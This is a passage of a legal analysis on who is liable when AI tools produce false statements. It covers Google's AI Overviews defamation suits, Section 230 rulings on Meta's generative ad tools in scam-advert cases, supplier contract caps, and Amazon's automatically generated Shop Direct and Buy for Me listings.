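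The ruined worktop is covered property if the buyer uses it at home, but her claim would also require a defective product. The kettle may be safe for people who know that it does not switch itself off, and its manufacturer did not write the listing. She could blame the software instead, but under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the older directive, that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column in the paper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction.

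The buyer could answer that a newspaper merely carries advice, whereas the listing tool created the false sentence, so the fault lies in how the software works. This distinction is fair, but if a court accepted it for every false sentence, the exclusion of information would have little effect on generative AI. No court had decided the point by early December 2026, and the new rules did not yet apply.

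The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have been more useful for purely financial losses. It covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. In some cases a court could have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would not have made providers liable without fault, and someone who had lost £30 would still have had little reason to sue. A competitor or a large retailer might have gained more from it.

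### Wolf River Electric and answers in Google's own name

A provider has a harder time disclaiming responsibility for a model's answers when it displays them on its own site. In March 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to the complaint, the summaries said that the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers about savings, using high-pressure tactics and hiding fees, although no such lawsuit existed.

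Google's software cited four kinds of source, including newspaper articles and a press release from the attorney general about other solar companies and lenders, but none mentioned Wolf River. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River listed about $388,000 in cancelled contracts, including one for $150,000 and another with a non-profit organisation for about $174,000. Liang lacked such evidence of actual harm. Wolf River's estimate of its total losses, $24.7 million for 2024 alone, will be much harder to prove.

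Google said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. PPC Land found that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced a false statement about a lawsuit. The complaint also says that a reader had to click "Show more" to see Google's notice that generative AI is experimental.

The case has not reached those issues. Google moved it from state to federal court in June 2025, but a federal judge sent it back to state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for the move (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). No later ruling was known by early December, so Google's liability remains undecided.

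Wolf River is suing mainly for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages someone's reputation, but it also relies on Minnesota's law on deceptive trade practices. Google was not selling solar panels, so the overviews were not commercial content in the usual sense. But the same issue could easily arise if an AI shopping assistant invented a safety recall of one brand's kettle and recommended another brand to the buyer. The first brand's manufacturer would sue the assistant's operator for the operator's own statement, and would not have to show that the operator helped a seller deceive anyone.

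### Disclaimers and links as a defence

Google's best argument may be that readers know these answers can be wrong. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it. Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told a federal court in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take its overviews as fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) says the judge let part of that case proceed in September.

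Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case about false accusations against an activist, also refused to dismiss the claim. The judge could not tell what warnings had appeared, or to whom, and postponed deciding their effect until the parties had exchanged evidence. In its motion, Google argued that the claimant had not properly alleged publication, malice or damages, and did not rely on hosting immunity. The judge did not find that Google had made the accusations with malice, or even that anyone except the claimant had read all of them.

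In May 2026, the Munich court LG München I went further and ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI overviews that a publishing house used subscription traps and operated under changing names. The overviews had confused the publisher with other companies, although none of the linked pages connected them. The court attributed the text to Google because Google's AI had selected, arranged and assessed the information in new words. It also rejected the argument that readers could check the links, noting that an overview would be much less useful if everybody had to verify it.

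The Munich judges thought Google could check a disputed overview against the pages it was based on. This does not really conflict with the Hangzhou ruling, because comparing one text with a few linked pages after a complaint is a much smaller task than verifying every answer beforehand, and the German order required Google only to stop, not to pay damages. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

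Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because users understand such results as summaries of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin ruling is closer to the law on misleading trade practices, since the Munich case was about a company's reputation. But its reasoning is convincing only for summaries that are faithful to their sources. If the software invents a kettle's safety record, that claim did not come from any of the websites being summarized.

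### What suppliers' contracts leave for the deployer

A seller that has refunded customers or settled a claim may want its suppliers to share the cost. It normally has a contract with the tool developer but not with the model provider, so it has to start with the developer, which may then ask the provider to contribute.

The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025 warned that output might be inaccurate and left customers to decide whether it was suitable. Anthropic's commercial terms also required customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The companies generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Providers often revise these terms, so a business needs the version it accepted.

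All three offered indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of claims by others, but mainly for claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. These might cover a copied photograph in a listing, but would not cover an invented safety claim. OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from the applications they built, so a tool developer that sues OpenAI over a false listing could face a claim from OpenAI.

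Suppose a listing tool invents the same claim for forty British sellers, each of whom pays the developer £30 a month and spends £5,000 on refunds. If the developer's terms also cap liability at the past year's fees, each seller can recover at most £360. If that cap fails and the developer has to pay the full £200,000, it may try to recover the money from the model provider. But if it spent £25,000 on the model in the past year, the provider's cap limits recovery to that amount, and the developer can recover it only if the provider broke the contract. A hallucination that the provider's terms expressly warned about may not be a breach.

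The caps are not always enforceable. Under the English Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that deals on its own standard terms often has to show that a limit on its liability is reasonable. A court would consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the seller could have obtained insurance or better terms elsewhere. A £360 limit seems hard to defend if the developer knew about the invented claim and left the tool running, but easier to defend if the seller ignored a clear instruction to review every listing. The Act may not protect a British seller whose contract with an American supplier is validly governed by foreign law. Large retailers can avoid much of this argument by negotiating higher caps and a specific indemnity for false product claims.

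English law also lets someone who has paid for damage claim a contribution from anyone else who is liable to the victim for the same damage. This right is little use against a model provider that owed the buyer no duty over her £30. It might help after an accident if the provider was also liable for the ruined worktop.

A business may be unable to pass on a fine. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the statute made the company itself responsible. A supplier could use the same argument against a seller that the CMA had fined for a false listing. The seller might reply that Safeway's penalty required intention or negligence, but a business can break the rule on misleading information without either.

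## Meta's advertising tools and scam adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has repeatedly relied on hosting immunity in lawsuits over scam adverts, because scammers ordered and paid for those adverts. Google did not rely on it when an activist sued the company in Delaware over false accusations by its AI. Meta's own software now helps advertisers write their adverts. If a platform's AI supplies some of the words in a false advert, American courts have to decide whether the advert is still somebody else's content. The same question applies to a marketplace that offers its sellers an AI tool for writing listings.

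No court has found that Meta's tools wrote the false statements in these cases. The judges had to assume the claimants' allegations were true and decided only whether the lawsuits could continue.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives a defendant immunity under three conditions. The defendant must operate an "interactive computer service", a category that includes nearly every website, social network and marketplace. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content, and the content must have come from someone else ("another information content provider").

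Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. An advert can therefore have two providers, and a platform that is one of them loses its immunity for the content it helped create. A seller is always a provider of its own listing, so the statute does not protect the seller, whether an employee or an AI agent wrote the text.

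"Development" could cover almost anything a website does to its users' posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed the term in 2008 in a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. It held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had no immunity for making users state their sex and sexual orientation and choose flatmates on that basis, which allegedly broke housing law. It was immune for a text box where users could write what they liked, even though some wrote discriminatory remarks there. The court said a site can correct a user's spelling and keep its immunity, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because the deletion creates the libel.

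Section 230 is a defence, so the platform has to prove that it applies. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) that claimants can usually get past an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that might defeat the defence. Even if the platform loses its immunity, the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

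### What the tools do with an advertiser's material

Advertisers buy space on Facebook and Instagram through Meta's Ads Manager. The *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Morris Kandinov LLP filed for a group of defrauded investors, describes three Ads Manager tools, mostly quoting Meta's help pages.

Flexible Format chooses among the images an advertiser has uploaded, arranges them, and decides whether a particular person sees the advert on Facebook or Instagram and in what form. Dynamic Creative takes several pictures, videos, headlines and buttons and combines them differently for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI. It can change the background of an image, lay text over it, write new versions of the advertiser's text, and insert a button that leads to a shop or a WhatsApp group.

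If the seller of the invented kettle uploads four photographs, three headlines and two buttons, Dynamic Creative can make 24 different adverts from them, all in the seller's own words. A combination can still mislead, for example if the software puts "half price today", which the seller wrote for one kettle, above a photograph of another. Advantage+ Creative poses a more obvious risk. If the seller types "steel kettle, 1.7 litres", the tool might add a false claim, which the seller never wrote, that the kettle is BPA-free.

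The investors' lawyers relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked for an advert directed at people "interested in making 10% weekly returns". At that rate, $100 would grow to about $14,200 in a year. Advantage+ produced versions with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. It also wrote new text that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady income from "our proven system", although the journalist had not mentioned any system.

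### Andrew Forrest's fake endorsements

The first important ruling on these tools came in a case brought by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Billionaire's Suit Over Fake Endorsements Of Phony Crypto* reports that Facebook adverts showed him promoting fake cryptocurrency schemes. Forrest said Meta had known about them since 2019, according to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a case summary.

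Forrest's lawyers argued that Meta itself produced the adverts from "basic material supplied by criminal scammers" (quoted in law professor Eric Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026), the tools would "mix and match" the scammers' pictures and text and use generative AI to favour the versions that viewers were more likely to click. In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case. He thought there was a factual dispute about how far Meta decided what the finished adverts looked like, and that the tools "could at least potentially contribute" to the adverts' illegality.

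This was generous to Forrest, because the scammers had supplied the false part of the adverts, which was his endorsement. Software that picks the most attractive photograph of him makes the lie more effective but doesn't add to it. But Meta had to prove its defence, and Forrest could not yet see Meta's records, so Pitts had some reason to let the case continue until the evidence showed what the tools had done.

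### Two rulings on 24 March 2026

Joshua Bouck, a fire captain in Los Angeles County, lost more than $865,000 in a share fraud that began with adverts on Instagram. Similar adverts on Facebook showed Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist who had nothing to do with them, offering free training and potential returns of 30 to 40 per cent a day. People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers spent months winning their trust and then told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education, a small company listed on Nasdaq. Meanwhile, accomplices were selling 240 million shares that the company had secretly issued. On 30 January 2025 the price fell from almost $8 to less than 15 cents. Bouck and the other claimants say the victims lost more than $300 million in total.

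They sued Meta, which argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), he reasoned that the claimants had accused Meta of "literally generating" text and images, and that Section 230 does not protect that degree of participation. He gave the Reuters test as an example, writing that the journalist had not come up with the fraudulent new wording, so "it was all Meta". He accepted that the tool would have written nothing without the scammers' prompting, but still regarded the words as Meta's creation.

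The weak point in the claimants' case is the link between the Reuters test and the adverts that the victims saw. The complaint does not identify any false sentence that Meta's AI wrote in those adverts. Its best evidence about them is a note in Meta's public advert library that the advertiser supplied images and text, which Meta's system combined. That sounds more like Dynamic Creative than Advantage+. At least 86 versions of the Subramanian advert existed, and the scammers may have written every false word in all of them. The claimants would have needed Meta's records to find out.

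On the same day Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth*. The claimants were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used to promote another Chinese share, which lost about 90 per cent of its value within minutes. They argued that Meta's software had amplified the false message and so helped to develop it. But they had stated in their own complaint that the scammers had made and uploaded the adverts. Seeborg called the amplification theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", meaning that the claimants had alleged only that Meta made the fraud easier. He considered the tools "content neutral". The Ninth Circuit had earlier taken the same view of the dating app Grindr and of a website whose discussion groups allegedly helped a man to buy the drugs that killed him.

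Both groups of scammers bought their adverts through Meta's ordinary system and may well have used the same tools. The results differed because the lawyers made different allegations. Seeborg gave the professionals 21 days to amend their complaint. In *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*, Smith, Mottahed and Fisher (2026) suggest that the professionals could use *Bouck* as a guide.

*Suddeth* is hard to reconcile with *Forrest*. A platform may lose its immunity for choosing which version of an advert a person is most likely to click, but not for choosing which person is most likely to click an advert, although the two are not very different. Courts would be more consistent if they asked who supplied the false information. A platform would then lose its immunity if it invented false information, but keep it if it only selected and arranged an advertiser's material, unless the arrangement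 itself created the falsehood.

A federal judge named Russell, however, has twice dismissed suits against Meta over fraudulent adverts, one about counterfeit coins and one about property, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*.

### What Meta knew if only software had looked

After overcoming Section 230, the investors in *Bouck* still had to show that they had a valid claim. Their main claim was that Meta had aided and abetted fraud, which in California requires that the defendant knew of the particular wrong and gave substantial help. Meta argued that knowing about scams in general is not the same as knowing about a particular one, and Seeborg agreed with that as a statement of law.

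Seeborg nevertheless let the claim continue because Meta reviews adverts before running them, and he thought these adverts were "facially ridiculous". If they had passed the review, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent. Meta answered that the review relied heavily on automated systems, which may miss violations. Seeborg found this "confounding" and wrote that Meta could not claim ignorance just because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ for an advert with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

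Two law professors criticised this part of the ruling. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thought Seeborg dealt superficially with the hard question of when a machine can be said to know something. Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objected that Meta had no specific knowledge of these adverts, and that the ruling penalises it for having automated review rather than no review at all.

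Their criticism is largely right. The court in Hamm treated a chatbot's words as the clinic's own, but did not need to decide what the clinic knew. A business can be responsible for a sentence nobody there has read, but it is much odder to say that it knew the sentence was a lie. A program that scans adverts for nudity and banned words may process Subramanian's picture without checking whether the offer is genuine. California's ban on blaming autonomous AI does not solve this problem, because the claimant still has to prove knowledge.

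The investors had a better argument than the one Seeborg emphasised. Their complaint cites Reuters reports that Meta banned advertisers only when its software rated them at least 95 per cent likely to be committing fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher rates. BLB&G (2026), a law firm that filed a separate complaint in May, also alleges that Meta charged these "penalty bids". Suppose the software rates 1,000 advertisers as 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent. If its ratings are accurate, about 900 of them are scammers, and Meta lets all 1,000 continue. The question is then what people at Meta knew, rather than what a machine knew, because people chose the threshold and decided what to charge advertisers below it. They might still say that they did not know which 900 were scammers, but they begin to look as if they chose not to find out.

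User reports are also more specific than automated review. Victims reported one of the Subramanian adverts several times in February 2025, and according to the complaint, Meta had still not removed it on 7 April. Those reports came after the share price had collapsed, so they are not evidence of what Meta knew when Bouck bought his shares. They would help anyone the same advert misled later. The claimants also allege that some of the impersonated firms had complained to Meta beforehand, which would help the claimants more.

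Tushnet also noted that if the adverts were so absurd that Meta must have known they were false, it is hard to see how the victims could reasonably have believed them. The months of friendly WhatsApp messages may partly explain how they could.

Seeborg's inference would rarely work against a marketplace. "BPA-free" is an ordinary claim about a kettle, and neither a person nor a program could tell from the listing alone that it was false. To prove that the marketplace knew, a buyer would need other evidence, such as earlier complaints or a supplier's data sheet in the marketplace's files.

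Seeborg also allowed a claim for negligence, which does not require knowledge. A commentator on The Volokh Conspiracy thought this was probably wrong, because California's highest court has ruled that people generally cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence, even from a defendant with whom they have no contract. If the commentator is right, a Californian who had only overpaid for a kettle could not recover the money from the platform in negligence either.

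### The securities statute that ended the case

On 11 June 2026, eleven weeks after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed their case for lack of jurisdiction, on grounds unrelated to AI (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction*, 2026).

In 1995 Congress made class actions for securities fraud harder to bring, and lawyers began to sue under state law instead. To stop this, Congress passed the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a covered security. Covered securities are, broadly, those listed on a national exchange.

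The investors pointed out that the adverts never mentioned China Liberal Education. Seeborg replied that, by their own account, they would not have joined the WhatsApp groups or bought the shares without the fake endorsements, so they could not claim that the adverts caused their losses but did not affect their purchases. Their argument for avoiding Section 230 had further weakened their position, because they had argued that some of the false statements were Meta's own, and a claim that a defendant's false statements led people to buy shares is a typical securities claim.

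They remained free to sue under federal securities law. Goldman doubted that they would, because such claims are difficult to plead and Meta would be hard to hold liable. Writing in Bloomberg Law, the law professor Seth Oranburg was more optimistic. Under a Supreme Court ruling on securities fraud, the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it, and Oranburg argued that a platform whose AI assembles the advert could qualify. But the scammers decided whether to run the campaign, and federal securities fraud also requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or at least recklessly.

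On 17 July another judge of the same court dismissed two related cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason. The investors in both have appealed (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 7 August 2026). The appeals concern the securities statute, so the Ninth Circuit could decide them without discussing AI-generated text.

| Case | Claimants | Alleged role of Meta's tools | Section 230 | Result |
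|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forrest*, June 2024 | A businessman whom scammers impersonated | Assembling and optimising adverts | Did not justify dismissal | Claim allowed to proceed |
| *Bouck*, March and June 2026 | Investors | Generating text and images | Did not justify dismissal | Dismissed under the securities statute |
| *Suddeth*, March 2026 | Financial professionals whom scammers impersonated | Promoting and targeting adverts | Barred most claims | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
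| *Daigneau* and *Irving*, July 2026 | Investors | Creating, optimising and targeting adverts | Not the reason for dismissal | Dismissed under the securities statute; appeals filed |

The 1998 Act applies only to claims involving securities, so it could not block a lawsuit over a listing for an ordinary product such as a kettle, however many buyers joined. It does not affect Forrest, who bought nothing. It also covers only suits on behalf of more than 50 people, so a victim such as Bouck could in principle sue Meta individually under state law.

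### Promises to remove scams

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held in *Calise*, another case about scam adverts on Facebook, that Section 230 does not protect a platform that breaks its own promise. If Meta had bound itself to act against such adverts, its duty came from that promise and not from its position as a publisher. The case has since returned to the Ninth Circuit over whether Meta made a binding promise. In August, Tech Justice Law (2026) and five other groups filed a brief supporting the users. They quote Facebook's 2021 terms, under which Meta "will take appropriate action" when it learns of harmful conduct. The trial judge had found that promise clear enough to enforce.

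Seeborg reached the opposite conclusion in both of his cases, finding only aspirations. The wording may partly explain the difference. According to the complaint in *Bouck*, by late 2024 Meta's terms said it "may take appropriate action based on our assessment". A marketplace that tells shoppers "we check every safety claim" makes a much firmer promise, and a shopper could rely on it regardless of who wrote the listing.

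### The platform's own words, or only a contribution?

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think Seeborg went further than necessary in *Bouck*. He could have denied immunity on the ground that Meta had allegedly contributed materially to the adverts. They argue that he exposed platforms to direct liability by calling the generated words Meta's own creation. Someone who aids another's false advertising is liable only if they knew about it, but the advertiser itself can be liable without knowledge or intent under the Lanham Act, the federal statute businesses use to sue over false advertising.

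The distinction matters, but the lawyers conflate immunity with liability. A platform loses Section 230 immunity if it either created the content or contributed materially to its illegality. Other laws then determine whether it is liable and what it must have known. In *Bouck*, Seeborg called the words Meta's creation but still required proof of knowledge, because the investors had sued for aiding and abetting. His description would become important if a business brought a direct claim. Showing that the platform had provided the tool would still not be enough, as the business would also have to prove that the advert was false, was likely to influence buyers and had harmed the business.

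Baran and colleagues also defend Meta's argument about neutrality. They argue that a generative tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, so it should be considered as neutral as one that suggests keywords. But a tool can treat all its users alike and still add false information for all of them. Goldman's reading of *Bouck* is more convincing, and suggests that Section 230 may cover text that a model repeats from the user's input but not new material it generates.

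This makes the seller's input very important when a marketplace's tool writes the listing. If the seller types "BPA-free" and the tool only rephrases it, the false information came from the seller, and the marketplace should keep its immunity, as it would after correcting the spelling. If the seller enters only the size and the material and the tool adds "BPA-free", the tool has supplied what makes the listing unlawful, and the marketplace should lose its immunity even under the narrower reading. Letting the seller approve the draft would probably not restore it, because the statute covers anyone responsible "in part".

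The case against immunity is stronger when a marketplace's AI listing writer invents a safety claim for an honest seller than it was in *Bouck*. Meta could argue that criminals had planned the fraud and used its tools to carry it out, but the marketplace would have no dishonest user to blame.

The choice between the two readings affects when the marketplace becomes liable. Suppose its tool adds "BPA-free" to forty kettle listings in March, and the first complaint arrives in May. If the words are the marketplace's own, the FTC could treat the listings as its deceptive statements from March, and a rival kettle maker that had lost sales could try suing under the Lanham Act. If the marketplace only contributed to the sellers' statements, a claimant who alleged aiding and abetting would have to show that it knew the words were false, which would be very difficult for the period before May. Liability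 under the FTC's means-and-instrumentalities doctrine would probably start around the same time. No appeals court has chosen between these readings for text that a platform's AI generated.

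## Amazon's automatically generated listings and the duties of marketplaces

Around Christmas 2025, small American shops that had deliberately stayed off Amazon discovered that it was offering their goods in listings that its software had generated from their websites. Unlike the advertisers who used Meta's tools, these shops had not asked for the content. Amazon was the marketplace, the tool developer and the deployer. Its system was also closer to a fully autonomous agent than most of the software in the decided cases, because it generated listings automatically and placed orders on shoppers' behalf.

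### How Shop Direct and Buy for Me work

Amazon launched Shop Direct in February 2025 to show shoppers products that it does not sell itself, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* (2026). A shopper who taps the "Shop Direct" button goes to the seller's website to buy the product. Some products also have a "Buy for Me" button. A shopper who taps it confirms the address, charges and payment method on Amazon's usual checkout page, and an AI agent then completes the purchase on the seller's website. Amazon says the seller handles delivery, returns, exchanges and customer service.

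According to Morton's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, Amazon told merchants that it creates the listings from public information on their sites and refreshes them regularly. It said that shops control the prices and pictures, but that it "may modify" titles and descriptions for its app. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026) reports that Amazon also said its AI systems check whether prices and descriptions are correct and goods are in stock, and that it takes no commission.

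The checks did not always work. Angie Chua, who runs the Californian stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, found a listing for one of her vinyl stickers illustrated with a pair of trousers, a product she has never sold. She also received orders for goods that were out of stock or removed from her shop, and had to cancel and refund several of them (Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026)). Hitchcock Paper, a stationer in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball it did not sell. The artist Sammy Gorin used Buy for Me to order a product from the password-protected wholesale section of her own site, which is meant only for approved retailers.

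Nobody has established where the picture of the trousers came from. Chua at first accused Amazon of using AI images and later called the picture a random stock image, while Amazon said it does not generate images of a brand's products. Either way, the picture apparently did not come from her shop, although Amazon had said shops control their pictures.

The shops dealt with the complaints. Sarah Burzio, who owns a stationery business, told Bloomberg that the mysterious orders had not worried her at first because they brought in customers, but then people began to complain about listings that did not match the goods (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026)). One merchant wrote on Reddit that half of the buyers in eight orders had telephoned to ask where their parcels were, apparently because they did not receive shipping messages sent to the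 addresses Amazon's agent had used. Another reported that buyers had disputed 28 per cent of such payments with their card companies, although this merchant had received only "a dozen or so" orders, so the figure represents three or four buyers. The same merchant said that Amazon had listed the goods at a markup, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account of who controls prices.

Amazon replied that it was testing the programs, that they helped small businesses reach new customers, and that it had received positive feedback. It said any business could opt out by email and Amazon would promptly remove its products. Chua's listings disappeared within a few days, but she said incomplete ones remained, with jumbled titles made from her search keywords.

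The scale of the problem is unknown. Chua's online survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and SiliconANGLE reported that more than 180 businesses had contacted her. Those figures measure objections to being listed, not false listings, and they come from people who had seen her campaign.

In March 2026 Amazon expanded Shop Direct. By then the program covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, tens of millions of which could be bought through Buy for Me. Merchants can now send Amazon their catalogue, prices and stock through data services they already use. These feeds should prevent many orders for sold-out goods, but not errors that Amazon's software adds when it rewrites a description. Shops are apparently still included unless they opt out. Chua consulted an intellectual property lawyer, but as of early December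 2026 no affected shop was known to have sued.

Buy for Me also separates the misleading statement from the sale. Suppose a shop's website accurately describes a steel kettle, but Amazon's listing falsely adds that the kettle is BPA-free. A shopper reads Amazon's listing, and Amazon's agent buys the kettle on the shop's site. The shop has delivered what it offered, so the buyer's real complaint is against Amazon, which wrote the false claim. Yet Amazon's arrangements send her to the shop for a refund.

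### Who writes an Amazon listing

Sellers supply the text for most marketplace listings. For others, they use the marketplace's tool to write or revise it. Shop Direct's unrequested listings differ from both because the marketplace produces them alone.

The boundaries are not always clear with Amazon's tools for its regular sellers. Its Seller Assistant can adjust prices and restock goods around the clock within limits the seller sets, according to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026). A seller who switches this on has at least chosen the tool and its limits. But according to a notice quoted on Amazon Seller Forums, Amazon publishes its AI's suggested changes to a listing if the seller does not respond by a deadline, and sellers cannot opt out of the suggestions. They can reject a suggestion, but a seller with thousands of listings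 may never see it.

During 2026 Amazon has also been using AI to shorten titles that exceed its character limits. Brand owners get 14 days to review the changes, and any seller can override them later (PPC Land's *Amazon forces 14 day review window on AI rewritten product titles*). Shortening can make a true title false, for example if the AI cuts "kettle with BPA-free lid" to "BPA-free kettle". A seller who was on holiday for those 14 days did not write the new title.

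The seller may still be held responsible. Sherman, in *Policing Your Brand in an AI Online Marketplace*, warns that brands may face regulatory scrutiny or lawsuits if Amazon's AI wrongly describes their goods as "natural" or "made in the USA". He advises them to monitor their listings and report errors. This advice is sensible for a regular seller, who can correct the text and profits from the sale. It is much less reasonable to hold a shop responsible for a listing that it neither requested nor knew about. The shop would take a greater risk if it discovered the error and kept filling orders without correcting the buyers' mistake.

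### What a shop could claim in the United States

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act gives businesses two possible claims, and Planet Green Cartridges' *First Amended Complaint for Damages* made both against Amazon. A false-advertising claim concerns commercial statements that misrepresent the nature, characteristics, qualities or origin of goods. A false-association claim concerns conduct likely to confuse people about whether one business is connected with another or has approved the other's goods or services.

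Planet Green refurbishes used printer cartridges. It alleged that other sellers on Amazon were passing off new copies as remanufactured cartridges, and that Amazon took no effective action despite receiving detailed evidence and holding more than a year of discussions with Planet Green (Planet Green Cartridges' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025)). The Ninth Circuit rejected the case in *Planet Green Cartridges, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025). It held that Section 230, the American hosting immunity, barred the claims about listings because the sellers had supplied the false statements. Neither Amazon's promotional emails nor its extensive control over how listings look changed that.

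The judges held that Section 230 did not cover false labels on cartridges that Amazon allegedly imported and distributed itself, because a physical shop would have no immunity for such labels. But the claims based on false statements failed because other companies had written the labels, and a retailer does not become the author of a product's advertising merely by selling the product. The judges also found that Amazon had no duty of care to Planet Green.

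Goldman, in *Amazon Isn't Liable for Marketplace Items That Make False Claims*, calls the appeals court's opinion "breezy", and it is not a binding precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 17 November 2025 (Robertson, 2025, *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings*), but that decision does not endorse the appeals court's reasoning. In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025), Amazon had pointed out that the appeals court relied on two independent grounds, so a ruling on Section 230 alone might not have changed the result.

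Both grounds depended on someone other than Amazon having written the false words. If Amazon's software adds "BPA-free" to a listing it has generated from a shop's website, neither ground applies to the addition. *Bouck*, the case about Meta's advertising tools, supports the same conclusion for text that a platform's AI invents. Amazon would have a better argument if its software had accurately copied an error from the shop's own page, because the shop would have published that information on the internet, even though it had not sent it to Amazon.

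A shop that sued Amazon for false advertising would have to show that Amazon made a false statement in commercial advertising, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it harmed the shop's sales or reputation. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that a business harmed in this way can sue even if it does not compete with the advertiser. The statement does not have to concern Amazon's own goods, because the statute expressly covers misdescriptions of "another person's goods". Listing a sticker with a picture of trousers misrepresents what the buyer will receive. Amazon might answer that it takes no commission and was not advertising anything of its own. The shop could reply that the listings promote Amazon's shopping service, which becomes more attractive if people can find everything there.

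The shop's main difficulty is that it may have suffered little harm. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, received about 16 orders through Buy for Me. Even if several had gone wrong, the refunds would have come to less than the cost of a federal lawsuit. A shop might be able to show damage to its reputation, but the merchant with the disputed payments put the total exposure at less than $10,000. A court could order Amazon to stop, and since 2020 American courts have presumed that a business that proves false advertising will suffer irreparable harm without an order. But Amazon already removes the products of shops that object, so an order for one shop would achieve little. A joint lawsuit to make the program opt-in would be more useful, but it would need a legal basis for requiring consent. False advertising law would not provide one where the listings are accurate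 and the goods are genuine.

The false-association claim fits the shops' main grievance better. Stewart had deliberately avoided Amazon, and Emi Moon, who runs the digital art brand Peachie Kei, told Modern Retail that she did not want her business "to be associated with Amazon". The shops would have to show that shoppers were likely to think they had agreed to sell there. Amazon says that it displays each shop's name clearly so that customers know who they are buying from. Naming the shop reduces confusion about who sells the goods, but it may strengthen the impression that the shop works with Amazon. One brand, which does not allow its wholesale customers to sell on Amazon, contacted Mochi Kids after finding its products there. This is some evidence of confusion, although it came from a supplier and not a shopper.

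Amazon could also rely on a 2015 ruling by the same appeals court. A watchmaker had complained that a search for its military-style watches on Amazon returned only other brands. The court held that clear labels made confusion unlikely among reasonably careful online shoppers. But that dispute was about which brand made a watch, not whether a shop had authorised Amazon to list it. American law also generally allows a business to use another firm's name to refer to that firm's genuine goods, as long as it does not suggest that the firm approves.

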